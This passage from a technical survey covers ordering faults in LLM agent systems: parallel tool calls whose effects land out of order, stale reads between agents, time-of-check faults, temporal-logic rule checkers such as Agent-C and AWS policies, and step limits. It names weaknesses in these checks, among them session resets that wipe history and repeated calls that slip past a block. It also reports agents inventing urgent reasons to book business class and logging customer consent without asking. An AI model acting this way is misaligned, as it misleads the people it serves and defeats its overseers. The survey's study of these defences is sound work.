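Effects came out of order more often in larger batches. With gpt-4o-mini, this happened in 4 of 12 batches of two calls and in all 18 batches of five. Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If the durations of *n* calls were independent draws from the same distribution, the calls would finish in the order they were issued with probability 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for two calls and 1/120 for five. Real durations are less random. Creating a database nearly always takes longer than switching on traffic, so a particular pair of calls may be reversed almost every time or almost never.

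To confirm the cause, Khan gave all the tools the same delay, and the reordering disappeared. With unequal delays, the effects followed the order of the delays in every run. The transcript listed the results in the order the calls were issued in all 33 batched steps, including the 24 in which the effects had occurred in a different order.

The figure of 22 in 30 is a poor guide to real deployments, because it depends on the delays Khan chose and on one task that suits batching badly. The work is a single-author preprint covering one framework, and gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024. Khan presents it as proof that the fault exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The difference between the models is more useful to operators, because the same harness and task were safe with one model and unsafe with the other, and operators have no specification showing which models batch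 dependent calls. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could introduce the fault without changing any code.

Users of LangChain's software have had related problems with real tools. In *Controlled Tool Calling in LangChain*, a developer with the username TheThingKnownAsKit describes an agent that operates a web browser. The browser software aborted, probably because one page action began while another was still in progress. In *How can I stop a particular tool from being called in parallel*, a developer using GPT-4o mini describes an agent that sometimes looked up a database's structure and queried it at the same time. Silent reordering would rarely appear in forum posts like these, because people post when something visibly breaks.

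*Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls* reports a similar-sounding but different fault, in which the transcript itself was out of order. Another agent's message landed between two tool results, and OpenAI's API rejected the conversation with an error, so the developer found out at once.

### Detecting reordered effects

Khan defines tool-effect reordering by comparing a list of writes in the order they were issued with a list in the order the runtime carried them out. The fault is present if there are at least two writes and the lists contain the same items in a different order. This definition has two drawbacks for an overseer. It treats a harmless swap of two unrelated writes the same as a deletion that runs before the backup it should follow. It also requires every write to appear in both lists, so it misses a batch in which a call ran too early, failed and wrote nothing.

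Counting inverted pairs gives more detail. Number the calls of a batch in issuance order and let *c*ᵢ be the time at which call *i* finishes. Two calls *i* < *j* form an inverted pair if *c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ. A batch of *n* calls has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the batch in the table has ten, of which five are inverted:

- create database and run migrations;
- create database and enable live traffic;
- run migrations and enable live traffic;
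- seed data and enable live traffic;
- build index and enable live traffic.

Four of the five involve the live traffic, so the overseer can see which call ran too early.

The transcript shows the order in which the calls were issued. To record the order in which they finished, a developer can wrap every tool in a few lines of code that take the next number from a shared counter when the tool returns and log it with the call's identifier. Claude Code's telemetry already works much like this. The target system's own log, if it has one, is better evidence, because a tool that starts a background job returns before the job finishes, and a slow network can delay the answer from a fast database.

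A batch without inverted pairs can still be faulty. Suppose creating the database takes one second and running the migrations takes two. The calls finish in the right order, but the migrations began when there was no database. Khan's formal model of sequential execution uses a stricter condition, under which a call may start only after the previous one has finished. If *s*ᵢ is the starting time of call *i*, then

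*s*ᵢ₊₁ > *c*ᵢ

for every call except the last. By this standard all 33 batches in the experiment were faulty, because ToolNode started dependent calls together in each of them. Ten simultaneous web searches would fail the test too, so an overseer should apply it only to calls that depend on each other.

### Executing the calls in issuance order

The simplest remedy is for the harness to run the calls in order, waiting for each to finish before starting the next. When Khan ran the model's 33 batches this way, none had reordered effects. Correct code would guarantee that outcome, so the result mainly shows that the change works in an existing framework. It also works with any model.

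Running tool calls sequentially is slower because a batch takes the sum of all the calls' durations, rather than the duration of the slowest call. The five calls in the table would take 14.5 seconds instead of 5.0. That short delay is worth accepting to launch a service correctly, but an agent that makes hundreds of independent searches would become much slower. Strands Agents lets the developer choose between "concurrent", the default, and "sequential".

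A sequential harness also needs a rule for failures. If creating the database fails, the harness should not go on to enable live traffic. It still has to answer the remaining calls, because OpenAI's API requires a response to every tool call, as the error message in *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls* shows. It can answer each one with a message that the call was not executed.

Executing calls in sequence does not help when a later call needs a value that an earlier one returns. In *How to specify sequential tool execution*, the forum user mhgrove describes an agent that fetched data with one tool and computed an answer from it with another, but ran both at once. The model had written the second call's arguments before seeing the data, so executing the calls in the right order would not have corrected them. The model has to issue such calls in separate steps, which requires an extra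 model call each time.

Developers can ask for one call per step with the setting `parallel_tool_calls`, but it doesn't work everywhere. LangChain's older guide *How to disable parallel tool calling* describes it as supported only by OpenAI. The setting had no effect for mhgrove, who used a Llama 4 model from another provider, although the prompt in that test also told the model to make as many simultaneous calls as it could. With help from another user, mhgrove then built a queue that kept the first call of a batch and released the others one by one. The first version never removed the finished call from the queue, so it executed that call in a loop until the framework's recursion limit stopped the run.

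TheThingKnownAsKit chose a lock, which keeps the calls from interfering with each other by letting only one tool use the browser page at a time. Python grants such a lock in the order the calls reach it. This is normally the order they were issued, but a call that has to wait for something else first can reach the lock after calls issued later.

It is possible to keep some of the speed if the harness can hold back finished work. Khan proves that a harness preserves issuance order if it lets the calls run in parallel but releases each effect only when that call and all earlier ones have finished. Effect *k* then appears at the time

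*e*ₖ = max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ).

With the durations in the table, the five effects would appear at 3.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.0 seconds. The batch would take no longer than before, and the live traffic would come last. This only works for tools that can prepare a change and publish it later. A migration can't be prepared without a database to run on, and no harness can hold back a payment once the bank has made it. Khan's experiment doesn't provide evidence for this method, because it ran the calls one at a time.

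*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system predicts an agent's next tool calls, runs them early on isolated copies of the files, and commits the results in the original order after checking that nothing they depended on has changed. The paper reports average speedups of 1.31 times on 100 software repair tasks and 1.35 times on 28 command-line terminal tasks. Both kinds of task mostly involve changes to files, which are easy to hold back.

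### Who knows which calls are independent

A harness could also run independent calls in parallel and the rest in sequence. Two calls are independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. The rule is easy to apply once someone has determined what each call reads and writes.

The model's own choice to batch calls is poor evidence of independence. In Khan's experiment, gpt-4o-mini batched dependent calls in every step.

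A tool's developer knows more about it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which every tool comes with a declaration of the data it reads and writes. For example, the declaration for the tool that changes a calendar event covers reading and writing the event with the given identifier, while the one for the search tool covers reading all events. From these declarations, a program can work out that changes to two different events may run together, but a change and a search may not. If the identifier isn't known in advance, the program assumes the call could touch any event.

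Few real tools come with declarations this precise. The Model Context Protocol has labels for tools that only read, that destroy data or that can safely run twice, but these are only hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools in which such labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. The labels do support a cautious rule of running neighboring read-only calls together and all other calls in the order they were issued. This is safe as long as the labels are correct.

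Another option is to ask a language model. *ParaAgent* (2026), a project on agents that act in parallel, gives a model the names, descriptions and required arguments of two tools and asks whether one must finish before the other starts. The model has to distinguish a hard dependency, in which one tool needs a value or state that the other produces, from a soft one, in which the tools usually appear in a certain order but the later one can be called without the earlier one. The model can miss a side effect that the developer left out of the descriptions.

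Enabling live traffic, as in Khan's example, would be a difficult case for all of these methods. The tool that does it may only change a router setting, without reading from or writing to the database. An accurate declaration would then present it as independent of the other four calls, and a model acting as judge could well call the dependency soft. Traffic has to come last because users should not reach an unfinished service, but this requirement comes from the operator's launch procedure, so a harness can enforce it only if the operator has written it down as a rule.

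## Agents that act on information another agent has changed

A harness that executes one agent's tool calls in the right order does not protect against a second agent changing the same system in the meantime. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which two agents each did their own task sensibly but together left a fault that neither reported.

The agents worked on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs programs as units called deployments. Each deployment uses a container image, a packaged version of a program. A faulty update had left three deployments, including the one for a service named geo, on a bad image. The repair agent had to find every affected deployment and restore the good image. The release agent had to prepare a canary for geo, a copy that later receives a small share of live traffic. To do this, the release agent had to read geo's current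 image and give the canary the same one.

1. The repair agent lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image.
2. At 4.5 seconds, the release agent reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, the release agent creates the canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent fixes the three deployments it found. The canary was not on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary had the bad image. No alarm went off because the canary would not run until the next release sent users to it.

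Each transcript looks correct by itself. The release agent copied the image it read, as instructed. The repair agent fixed everything on its list, and its closing check showed the canary, but the agent judged the canary to be outside the incident. An overseer can see the fault only by comparing each agent's reads with the other's writes. The release agent read geo's image before the repair, and the repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed, so each acted as if it had worked first. Database engineers call a concurrent run serializable if its result matches that of running the participants one at a time in some order. This run isn't serializable, because either order would have left the canary with the good image.

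The agents influenced each other only through the cluster, and logical clocks don't capture that influence. An overseer therefore needs the cluster's records or a shared clock to merge the two transcripts.

### Stale reads and lost updates

A stale read is a value that an agent read and acts on after someone else has changed it. The repair agent's list of deployments was stale when it made its fixes. When the release agent created the canary, however, its information was still correct. That information went out of date 2.1 seconds later, so checking geo's image again just before creating the canary would not have helped.

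In a lost update, two agents start from the same version of an item and the later write erases the earlier one. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a function in a shared file while another fixes a bug in a different function. Each saves the whole file, so whichever saves last removes the other's work.

Khan produced this fault in Letta, software that lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents had to add a step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error, so an average of one per round survived. Khan also reproduced a bug that users had reported in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A to-do list was visible while the agent worked but vanished when it finished, because a later component overwrote the list with an empty value.

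Ordinary programs have these faults too, but agents leave far more time for them to occur. A tool call often takes a few milliseconds, while the model may run for seconds or minutes between reading an item and acting on it. Other agents can change the item several times in that interval.

### Locking and optimistic control

Databases prevent such faults mainly in two ways. One is two-phase locking, in which a participant takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it, and keeps its locks until it finishes. Several participants can read an item together, but a writer must wait until no other participant holds a lock on it.

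Optimistic concurrency control lets participants work without waiting for each other. The system records what each participant reads and keeps that participant's changes in a private copy. When the participant finishes, the system checks whether anyone else has changed those items since they were read. If not, it applies the participant's changes to the shared data. Otherwise, it discards them and the participant starts again.

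Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary run with both methods. Under locking, the release agent could not create the canary because the repair agent held a lock on the whole range of deployments, and the repair agent could not fix geo because the release agent held a lock on it. After about 16 seconds, this left both agents stuck in a deadlock. The system made the release agent give up its locks and start over, and it then had to wait for the repair agent to finish. Under optimistic control, the repair agent finished first, and the release agent failed its check and lost about 32 seconds of work. Both methods gave the canary the good image, but both took longer than running the agents one after the other.

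Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither method suits agents, mainly because model calls are slow. A lock that a database holds for milliseconds can last for minutes when an agent holds it, and a restart repeats all the model calls as well as the tool calls. Agents also read broadly. An agent that searches a whole code repository has read every file in it, so a change to any file counts as a conflict, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Optimistic control has a further problem on a live cluster, which has no private copy in which to hold changes, so a command has to take effect before the agent can see what it does.

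### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent is a layer of software between the agents and their tools. It gives the agents an order when they start, lets them work at the same time, and aims for the result they would have produced one by one in that order. It does this with four rules:

- When an agent reads an item, it gets the value it would see at its place in the order, without the changes of later agents.
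- If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the later agent receives a notification. Its model judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
- If two writes reach the system in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them. Each tool that writes comes with instructions for undoing its effect.
- If a tool has an effect that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email, an agent can use it only after all earlier agents have finished.

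Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Without this restriction, two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, and one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* while another sets *y* to half of *x*. If both are notified of every change, each new value of *x* requires a new value of *y*, which requires a new *x*, and so on. With a fixed order, the earlier agent sets *x* to 4 and is done. The later agent may set *y* to 4 based on the old *x*, but after the notification it corrects *y* to 2 and stops.

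In the canary run, the repair agent came first in the order. When it fixed geo, CoAgent notified the release agent, which read the image again and corrected the canary with a single command. The correction was finished 6.4 seconds after the fix.

| Method | Canary run (seconds) | Canary's final image | Average speed on ten workloads (one at a time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 | Good | 1.00 |
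| No coordination | 31.8 | Bad | about 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 | Good | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 | Good | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | Good | 1.4 |

Lyu and colleagues ran each of the ten two-agent workloads ten times with each method. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within about 5% of the result of running the agents one at a time. In five of its hundred runs, an agent received the notification but wrongly judged it irrelevant. CoAgent used 15% more tokens than running the agents one at a time, and optimistic control used 83% more.

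These figures describe what happens when agents conflict. Lyu and colleagues took tasks from two existing benchmarks, where tasks never compete for the same item, and wrote a second task for each one to force a conflict. CoAgent also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes. Ordinary shell commands don't, so operators can't simply attach CoAgent to an agent that works through a shell. CoAgent includes a separate agent that builds tools with these declarations on request.

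The older methods look cheaper in Khan's measurements. With GPT-4o, a form of optimistic control cost about as much as no protection in most comparisons, and used about 8% more tokens in one closer comparison. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in one of the three workloads, both methods discarded the reviewing agent's change in every session, so the low cost there does not cover completing the reviewer's work. Also, a retry in Khan's test of heavier contention repeated one model reply, while a restart in the CoAgent tests repeated an agent's whole task. The extra tokens in Khan's heavier-contention test rose in proportion to the share of attempts that the system rejected, so an operator choosing a method needs to know how often agents conflict. The published evidence on this seems inconsistent.

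### How common stale reads are

Khan counts a stale read by comparing three times. Let *r* be when an agent reads an item, *w* when another agent writes to it, and *c* when the first agent commits its own work. The read is stale if

*r* < *w* < *c*

and the new value differs from the one the agent read.

Khan applied this test to six scenarios modeled on published examples for LangGraph and AutoGen, another agent framework, with 100 sessions of each. In one scenario, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace with fields for the task, the progress and notes. The test found stale reads in 90 of its 100 sessions, 89 of which involved two different agents. It found none in the 500 sessions of the other five scenarios, which had no shared workspace. Khan acknowledges that this contrast follows largely from the definition, since agents can't overwrite shared items that don't exist.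 Still, the 90 sessions show that stale reads can be routine in an ordinary design, even when agents take turns.

Many of those stale reads may have been harmless. In one session, the executor read a task that began "Plan and execute", and the planner later changed the opening to "Continue executing". To find out when a stale value matters, Khan gave agents the same context with either the old or the new value and compared their decisions. The decisions differed in all 43 cases for a reviewer assessing a document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer, and in none of 100 for an editor writing its own text. These agents came from other workloads, so the results can't be used to correct the figure of 90.

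Khan also ran the test on MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,242 annotated runs, many of them failures, from seven multi-agent frameworks. The test found no stale reads in the 600 runs that Khan's software could convert into reads and writes. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs with a stale read is 0.61%. However, a stale read requires one agent to read a shared item before another writes to it, and this happened in few of the 600 runs. The other 642 runs remain untested. The conversion may also have missed some stale reads, because it identified items partly by tool name, and two tools can change the same file.

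Yang and colleagues argue that faults of this kind account for a substantial share of multi-agent failures. They cite the MAST collection, where 36.9% of failures fall under misalignment between agents, and attribute these to stale reads and inconsistent state. They also cite Silo-Bench, a test of cooperation between agents, where 37.2% of failures were answers submitted too early and 29.9% were failures to agree. They attribute the first to missing synchronization and the second to conflicting states.

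These percentages don't measure how often agents read stale information. The MAST figure covers failures under a broad label, and Khan describes the collection's categories as failures of reasoning and coordination. An agent that ignores another agent's advice can be misaligned without having read anything stale.

The figures in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are less directly relevant here. The study divided a problem's data among agents that had to exchange messages or files to solve it. The agents acted in rounds, and whatever they sent in one round became visible at the start of the next. An agent that answers before receiving the information it needs is acting out of order, but nobody has overwritten its share of the data. Liu and colleagues attribute the main failure to reasoning, because agents often gathered enough information but failed to combine it. Three researchers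 worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the test is unlikely to explain the difference in interpretation.

The results conflict directly only over MAST. If stale reads caused most of the misalignment there, Khan should have found some in 600 runs. Finding none is evidence against Yang and colleagues' explanation, though it doesn't settle the question for half of the collection. Their argument also applies only to agents that share changeable data, and few of the runs Khan converted involve such agents.

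A comparison they cite supports their position better. It tested programming agents that worked either in one shared folder or in separate copies. The agents with separate copies, which the system checked when merging, succeeded on 63.3% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for those sharing a folder and 57.2% for a single agent. The result suggests that interference can cancel out the benefit of adding agents, although the checks at merging may explain some of the difference. Nobody has measured how often stale reads cause failures in deployed systems.

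### When a single agent's check goes out of date

An agent can act on outdated information even when no other agent is involved. For example, it may find a free slot in a shared calendar and book it after a human colleague has already taken it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. An attacker can exploit it, for example by replacing a file after the agent has checked it.

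Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that each need at least two tool calls. By examining the correct sequence of calls by hand, they judged 56 tasks to be vulnerable, meaning that a later call relied on something an earlier one had read and that could change in between. They then tested three defenses with GPT-4o:

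- Rewriting the user's request to discourage a separate check reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own call sequences and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Combining two calls into one tool, tested on the messaging tasks, cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defenses, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, this is a difference of about three runs, and a run counts as vulnerable if the state could have changed between the two calls, even if it didn't. The shorter gap between the calls is a clearer benefit, and it comes from combining them into one tool, which removes the model's reasoning step in between. A combined tool doesn't help when the model needs the first result to decide what to do.

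The calendar can change even in 0.07 seconds. The gap closes completely only if the calendar itself checks the slot and books it in one indivisible operation. For instance, an agent could send its booking with the version of the calendar it read, and the calendar could reject the booking if that version is no longer current.

### What the log has to record

An overseer can also use versions to find these faults afterwards. For every read, the log must record the run, the item and the version the agent received. For every write, it must record the version the agent replaced and the one it created. Claude Code's events carry identifiers that group and order the tool calls, but none gives the version of what a tool read.

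The system that stores the item should assign the version numbers, because all changes pass through it. An overseer can then put the reads and writes of an item in order without comparing the agents' clocks. Lists need version numbers too. In the canary run, the repair agent had an outdated list of deployments, and a log that recorded only the version of each existing deployment would not have shown that the list was outdated.

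With such a log, a program can search for faults by drawing arrows between runs:

- from a run that wrote a version to any run that read it;
- from a run that wrote a version to the run that replaced it;
- from a run that read a version to the run that replaced it.

Each arrow points from the run that must come first to the one that must come later. If the arrows form a circle, the runs conflict, because running them one at a time in any order could not have produced these reads and writes. In the canary run, the repair agent read version 1 of the list and the release agent created version 2, so one arrow points from the repair agent to the release agent. The release agent read version 1 of geo and the repair agent created version 2, so another arrow points back and completes the circle.

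*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that keeps part of this record automatically. The server records the version of every item an agent requests and checks that those versions are still current when the agent saves its work. In Khan's example, an agent reads version 3 of a database description and writes a script based on it. Meanwhile, another agent changes the description to version 4, so the server rejects the script and the first agent has to read the description again. This check would still have let the release agent create its canary, because geo had not changed yet. Finding that fault requires searching both complete runs.

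The server can record only the reads that pass through it. On Khan's main workload, it recorded requests for only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to in a single step. An agent can use something it read many steps earlier, because the text is still in its transcript. When the server kept each agent's reads for the whole session, coverage rose, but Khan estimates it stayed below 70% of the items that agents used. A program that searches a log should therefore treat everything an agent has read since the start of its run as a possible basis for its next action. This will produce false alarms, for example when someone adds a line to a file that the agent read but did not rely on. To rule these out, an overseer needs the item's old and new contents as well as its version numbers.

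## Checking that required steps come first

An agent can break a rule about which step must come first even when its run has no stale reads or reordered effects. For example, a customer-service agent might pay a refund before checking the customer's identity. To detect this automatically, an overseer needs a program that compares the agent's calls with the written rule. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, is one such program with published measurements. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers another to customers who run agents in its cloud.

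### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic. Its linear form treats a run as a sequence of steps, and at each step a statement such as "the agent requests a refund" is either true or false. Three operators matter here:

- G *p* ("globally") means that *p* is true at every step from now on;
- F *p* ("eventually") means that *p* is true now or at some later step;
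- *p* W *q* ("weak until") means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or for the whole run if *q* never does.

The rule "a refund only after a successful identity check" then becomes

¬refund W verified

where "verified" becomes true when the check returns a matching customer. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write a travel agent's rule in the same form: no booking until the agent has checked the distance. An agent that does nothing at all satisfies this rule, so they add a second one with F, which requires a successful booking before the run ends.

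A rule that requires an earlier step can easily omit the condition that the step succeeded. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a deployment agent whose tests must pass before it deploys a program, but its rule only requires the agent to have called the test tool, so a run with failed tests would satisfy the rule. A rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* does check the outcome, permitting a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares returned "approved" within the previous hour.

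### A five-call run

Software can translate a formula like this into a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and changes state according to a fixed table. The refund rule needs three states.

| Current state | After a successful identity check | After a refund | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Violated | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
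| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is an invented run, with the state after each call.

| Call | Tool and result | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check: "user not found" | Unverified |
| 2 | Look up the refund policy: text returned | Unverified |
| 3 | Refund: paid | **Violated: the rule breaks here** |
| 4 | Identity check: customer found | Violated |
| 5 | Send confirmation: sent | Violated |

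The identity check at call 4 succeeds too late to make the run valid. A checker would still pass the run if it only tested whether both steps were present, or if it counted the failed attempt at call 1 as an identity check.

The refund in call 3 would have followed the rule if call 1 had found the customer, even though its name and arguments would have been the same. The checker therefore has to follow the session from its first call, although for this rule it only has to remember the current state. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defenses shipped with agents judge single calls or prompts and don't use this history.

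If a session involves several customers, the checker needs a separate state for each. Otherwise it would allow a refund to one customer after a check of another customer's identity. Anand and colleagues track every route separately for this reason, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

*Sapien* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the policy specifies the allowed sequences of calls. The system permits a call only if the history plus that call could begin an allowed sequence. This also stops unwanted actions that nobody thought to forbid, but the policy's author has to anticipate every legitimate way of doing the task.

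### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C reaches its verdicts with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Its *Before* rule translates into the condition that for every refund at position *t* there is a successful identity check at some position *t*′ < *t*. The rule can also compare the arguments and results of the two calls, and look up facts in the store's database, such as who owns an order. Agent-C handles each call as follows:

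1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any database facts that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the record of the run and asks the solver whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in the transcript.

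A refund that comes before the identity check violates the required order at step 3, because no later action can put the check before it. A rule that every opened file must later be closed can't be violated at that step, since the agent may still close the file. Agent-C checks such rules when the agent tries to finish.

With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. The developers compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small public model. On retail tasks, resending the prompt lowered the success rate from 42.1% to 36.5% and raised the average output per call to the agent from 359 to 600 tokens.

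### Rule-following, task success and cost

The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. They repeated the experiments three times. The table gives percentages of tasks. A success means the agent finished the task and followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, no checker | Succeeded, no checker | Succeeded with Agent-C |
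|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of tasks. The developers prove that the system never allows a call that breaks a written rule, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't show that the written rules cover the company's whole policy.

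The rise in success is more informative, because a checker could easily have kept the agents from finishing their tasks. The rise is modest for the two commercial models. According to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the average over all 165 tasks rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about five tasks, and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. An earlier abstract gave higher averages, which don't match the paper's own tables. Some of the gain may come from the definition of success, because an unchecked agent that completes a refund but skips the identity check counts as having failed.

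For each setting, the developers also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as a refund to a different account. Without a checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in five of the 17 shop tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, no model completed a harmful action. This follows from the perfect rule-following, because the developers counted an action as harmful only if it broke the policy.

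Agent-C made ordinary tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, a task took 480 seconds on average, 44% longer than the 333 seconds it took without a checker. These times cover the entire conversation, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from the solver. AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules, took 409 seconds but followed the policy in only 84.1% of shop tasks. With the same model, it succeeded on 38.7% of airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C.

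### Blocking a call or flagging it later

Checking a run after it ends doesn't slow the agent down, and a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work. But a check at that point can't recover a refund that the shop has already paid. A checker that blocks calls can prevent the payment, which may change the rest of the run. In the five-call example, the blocked refund would leave the state at "unverified", the identity check at call 4 would change it to "verified", and the agent could then request the refund again.

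Whether agents recover in this way depends on what happens after the block. *AgentLTL* tested seven models on invented procedures of up to 50 calls, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the first, the checker only scored the finished run. In the second, it blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the same call through if the model repeated it. This improved rule-following in five models, while the other two, both strong models, did slightly worse. The third setting ended the run after repeated violations, and four models did worst there because they had no chance to correct themselves. Letting a repeated call through is reasonable in a test with arithmetic tools, but a rule about refunds would fail if an agent could get past it by repeating the call.

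The models in that test rarely repeated a blocked call, but Anand and colleagues saw agents under other checkers make the same blocked call over and over, often because the checker's response did not include what to do instead. Their system, MENTOR, returns the name of the missing step when it blocks a call, and prevents the agent from finishing until every required step is done. They counted a task as passed only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. On 57 shop tasks, the pass rate of GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26%, a difference well within the margin of error. The benchmark tests correctness separately from the shield's rules, so if those rules are an imperfect translation of the manual, the agent can still fail even when the shield blocks every violation of them.

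Blocking can also hide attempted violations from the overseer. When Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with an acceptable one, the record of the run contains only the replacement, so an agent that tried to skip the identity check in every session would appear to follow the rule. AWS preserves the attempt by recording a denied call as an error event. Its customers can also run a rule in log-only mode before enforcing it, to find out how often it would have blocked legitimate work.

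### What the rules leave out

Someone has to turn the policy into rules, and small omissions can make those rules wrong. The shop's policy in τ-bench lets customers prove their identity with an email address or with a name and postcode. Agent-C's published example of the rule mentions only the email lookup, so if it were enforced alone, it would block an agent that had properly identified a customer by name and postcode.

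A language model can do the translation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set of Agent-C rules from the shop's policy, and in a test with Qwen3-8B they produced the same rates of rule-following and success as the hand-written ones. Anand and colleagues also used a language model, and had a second one write example runs to test the rules. They found weaker translators lowered compliance, and they warn that agreement with the examples doesn't prove the rules are correct. Some mistakes are also harder to find in rules about sequences. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's mathematical tools for analyzing ordinary access policies don't work on these rules.

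A correct rule can still depend on poor evidence. For actions that need the customer's consent, Agent-C's developers added a tool that records the customer's approval. The rule is satisfied even if the agent calls this tool without asking the customer. Anand and colleagues observed similar behavior in AI travel agents, which often invented an urgent reason to book business class.

A required step can also have happened too long ago. Under a plain precedence rule, one backup permits every later deletion, even of data added after the backup. AWS's rules can require the earlier step to fall within a time window of up to 24 hours. That would block a deletion that relies on last week's backup, but it would still allow the deletion of data changed five minutes after today's backup.

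### Parallel calls and split sessions

A checker that examines only the order of requests can approve a backup followed by a deletion, but a harness that runs both at once may carry out the deletion first. It is safer for the checker to refuse the deletion until the backup's result arrives. AWS tells developers to wait for the first response before they send a request that depends on it. Even this isn't enough if the backup tool starts a background job and returns a result before the job finishes.

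Rules that forbid an action after an earlier event fail the opposite way, by permitting an action they should block. Suppose an agent may not send messages outside the hospital once it has read a patient's record. If it requests both actions together, the checker may permit the message because the history doesn't yet show that the agent has read the record. Another agent could also invalidate a check by changing a customer's order between the check and the refund, because Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the database facts it looks up.

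The history can also be lost, because AWS stores it under a session identifier chosen by the caller, and a new identifier starts with an empty history. This happens, for example, if an application ties the session identifier to another identifier that changes when a user clears a conversation. For the refund rule, losing the history is inconvenient but safe, because the agent has to check the customer's identity again. It is dangerous for the hospital rule, since the agent could read the record in one session and send the message in the next. AWS warns that an application that creates a new identifier for every request effectively disables rules of this kind.

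Merging sessions has the reverse effect. If an AWS gateway doesn't authenticate its callers, everyone who uses the same session identifier shares one history, and one caller's identity check can count towards another's refund. The rule has to specify the customer to prevent this.

AWS also ends open sessions when an administrator adds or updates a rule about sequences. The next request in each session fails with an error, and the agent has to start a new session, in which the steps it had already completed properly no longer count.

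## Step limits and the loops they miss: a scan of 6,549 agent projects

A run can obey every rule about the order of its steps and still never end. For example, the refund rule forbids a payment before the identity check, but it allows an agent to look up the refund policy a thousand times. Most agent frameworks therefore also limit how long a run can last, whatever the agent is doing.

A step limit caps the number of steps in a run, and a nesting limit caps how many levels deep agents may start other agents. A timeout ends a run or a single tool call after a set time, and a budget ends a run once it has used a set number of tokens or amount of money. An operator usually needs more than one of these. If a harness checks its step limit only between steps, only a timeout can end a run that is stuck on a tool that never returns. But a fast loop can make hundreds of model calls before a one-hour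 timeout ends it.

Some settings that look like limits don't end a run. CrewAI's *Agents*, a guide to a framework for teams of agents, lists a setting that caps requests per minute. At 10 requests per minute, a looping agent can still make 14,400 requests a day.

### What the default limits count

| Software | Setting | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python | `recursion_limit` | Super-steps | 10,007 | Error |
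| LangGraph for JavaScript | `recursionLimit` | Super-steps | 25 | Error |
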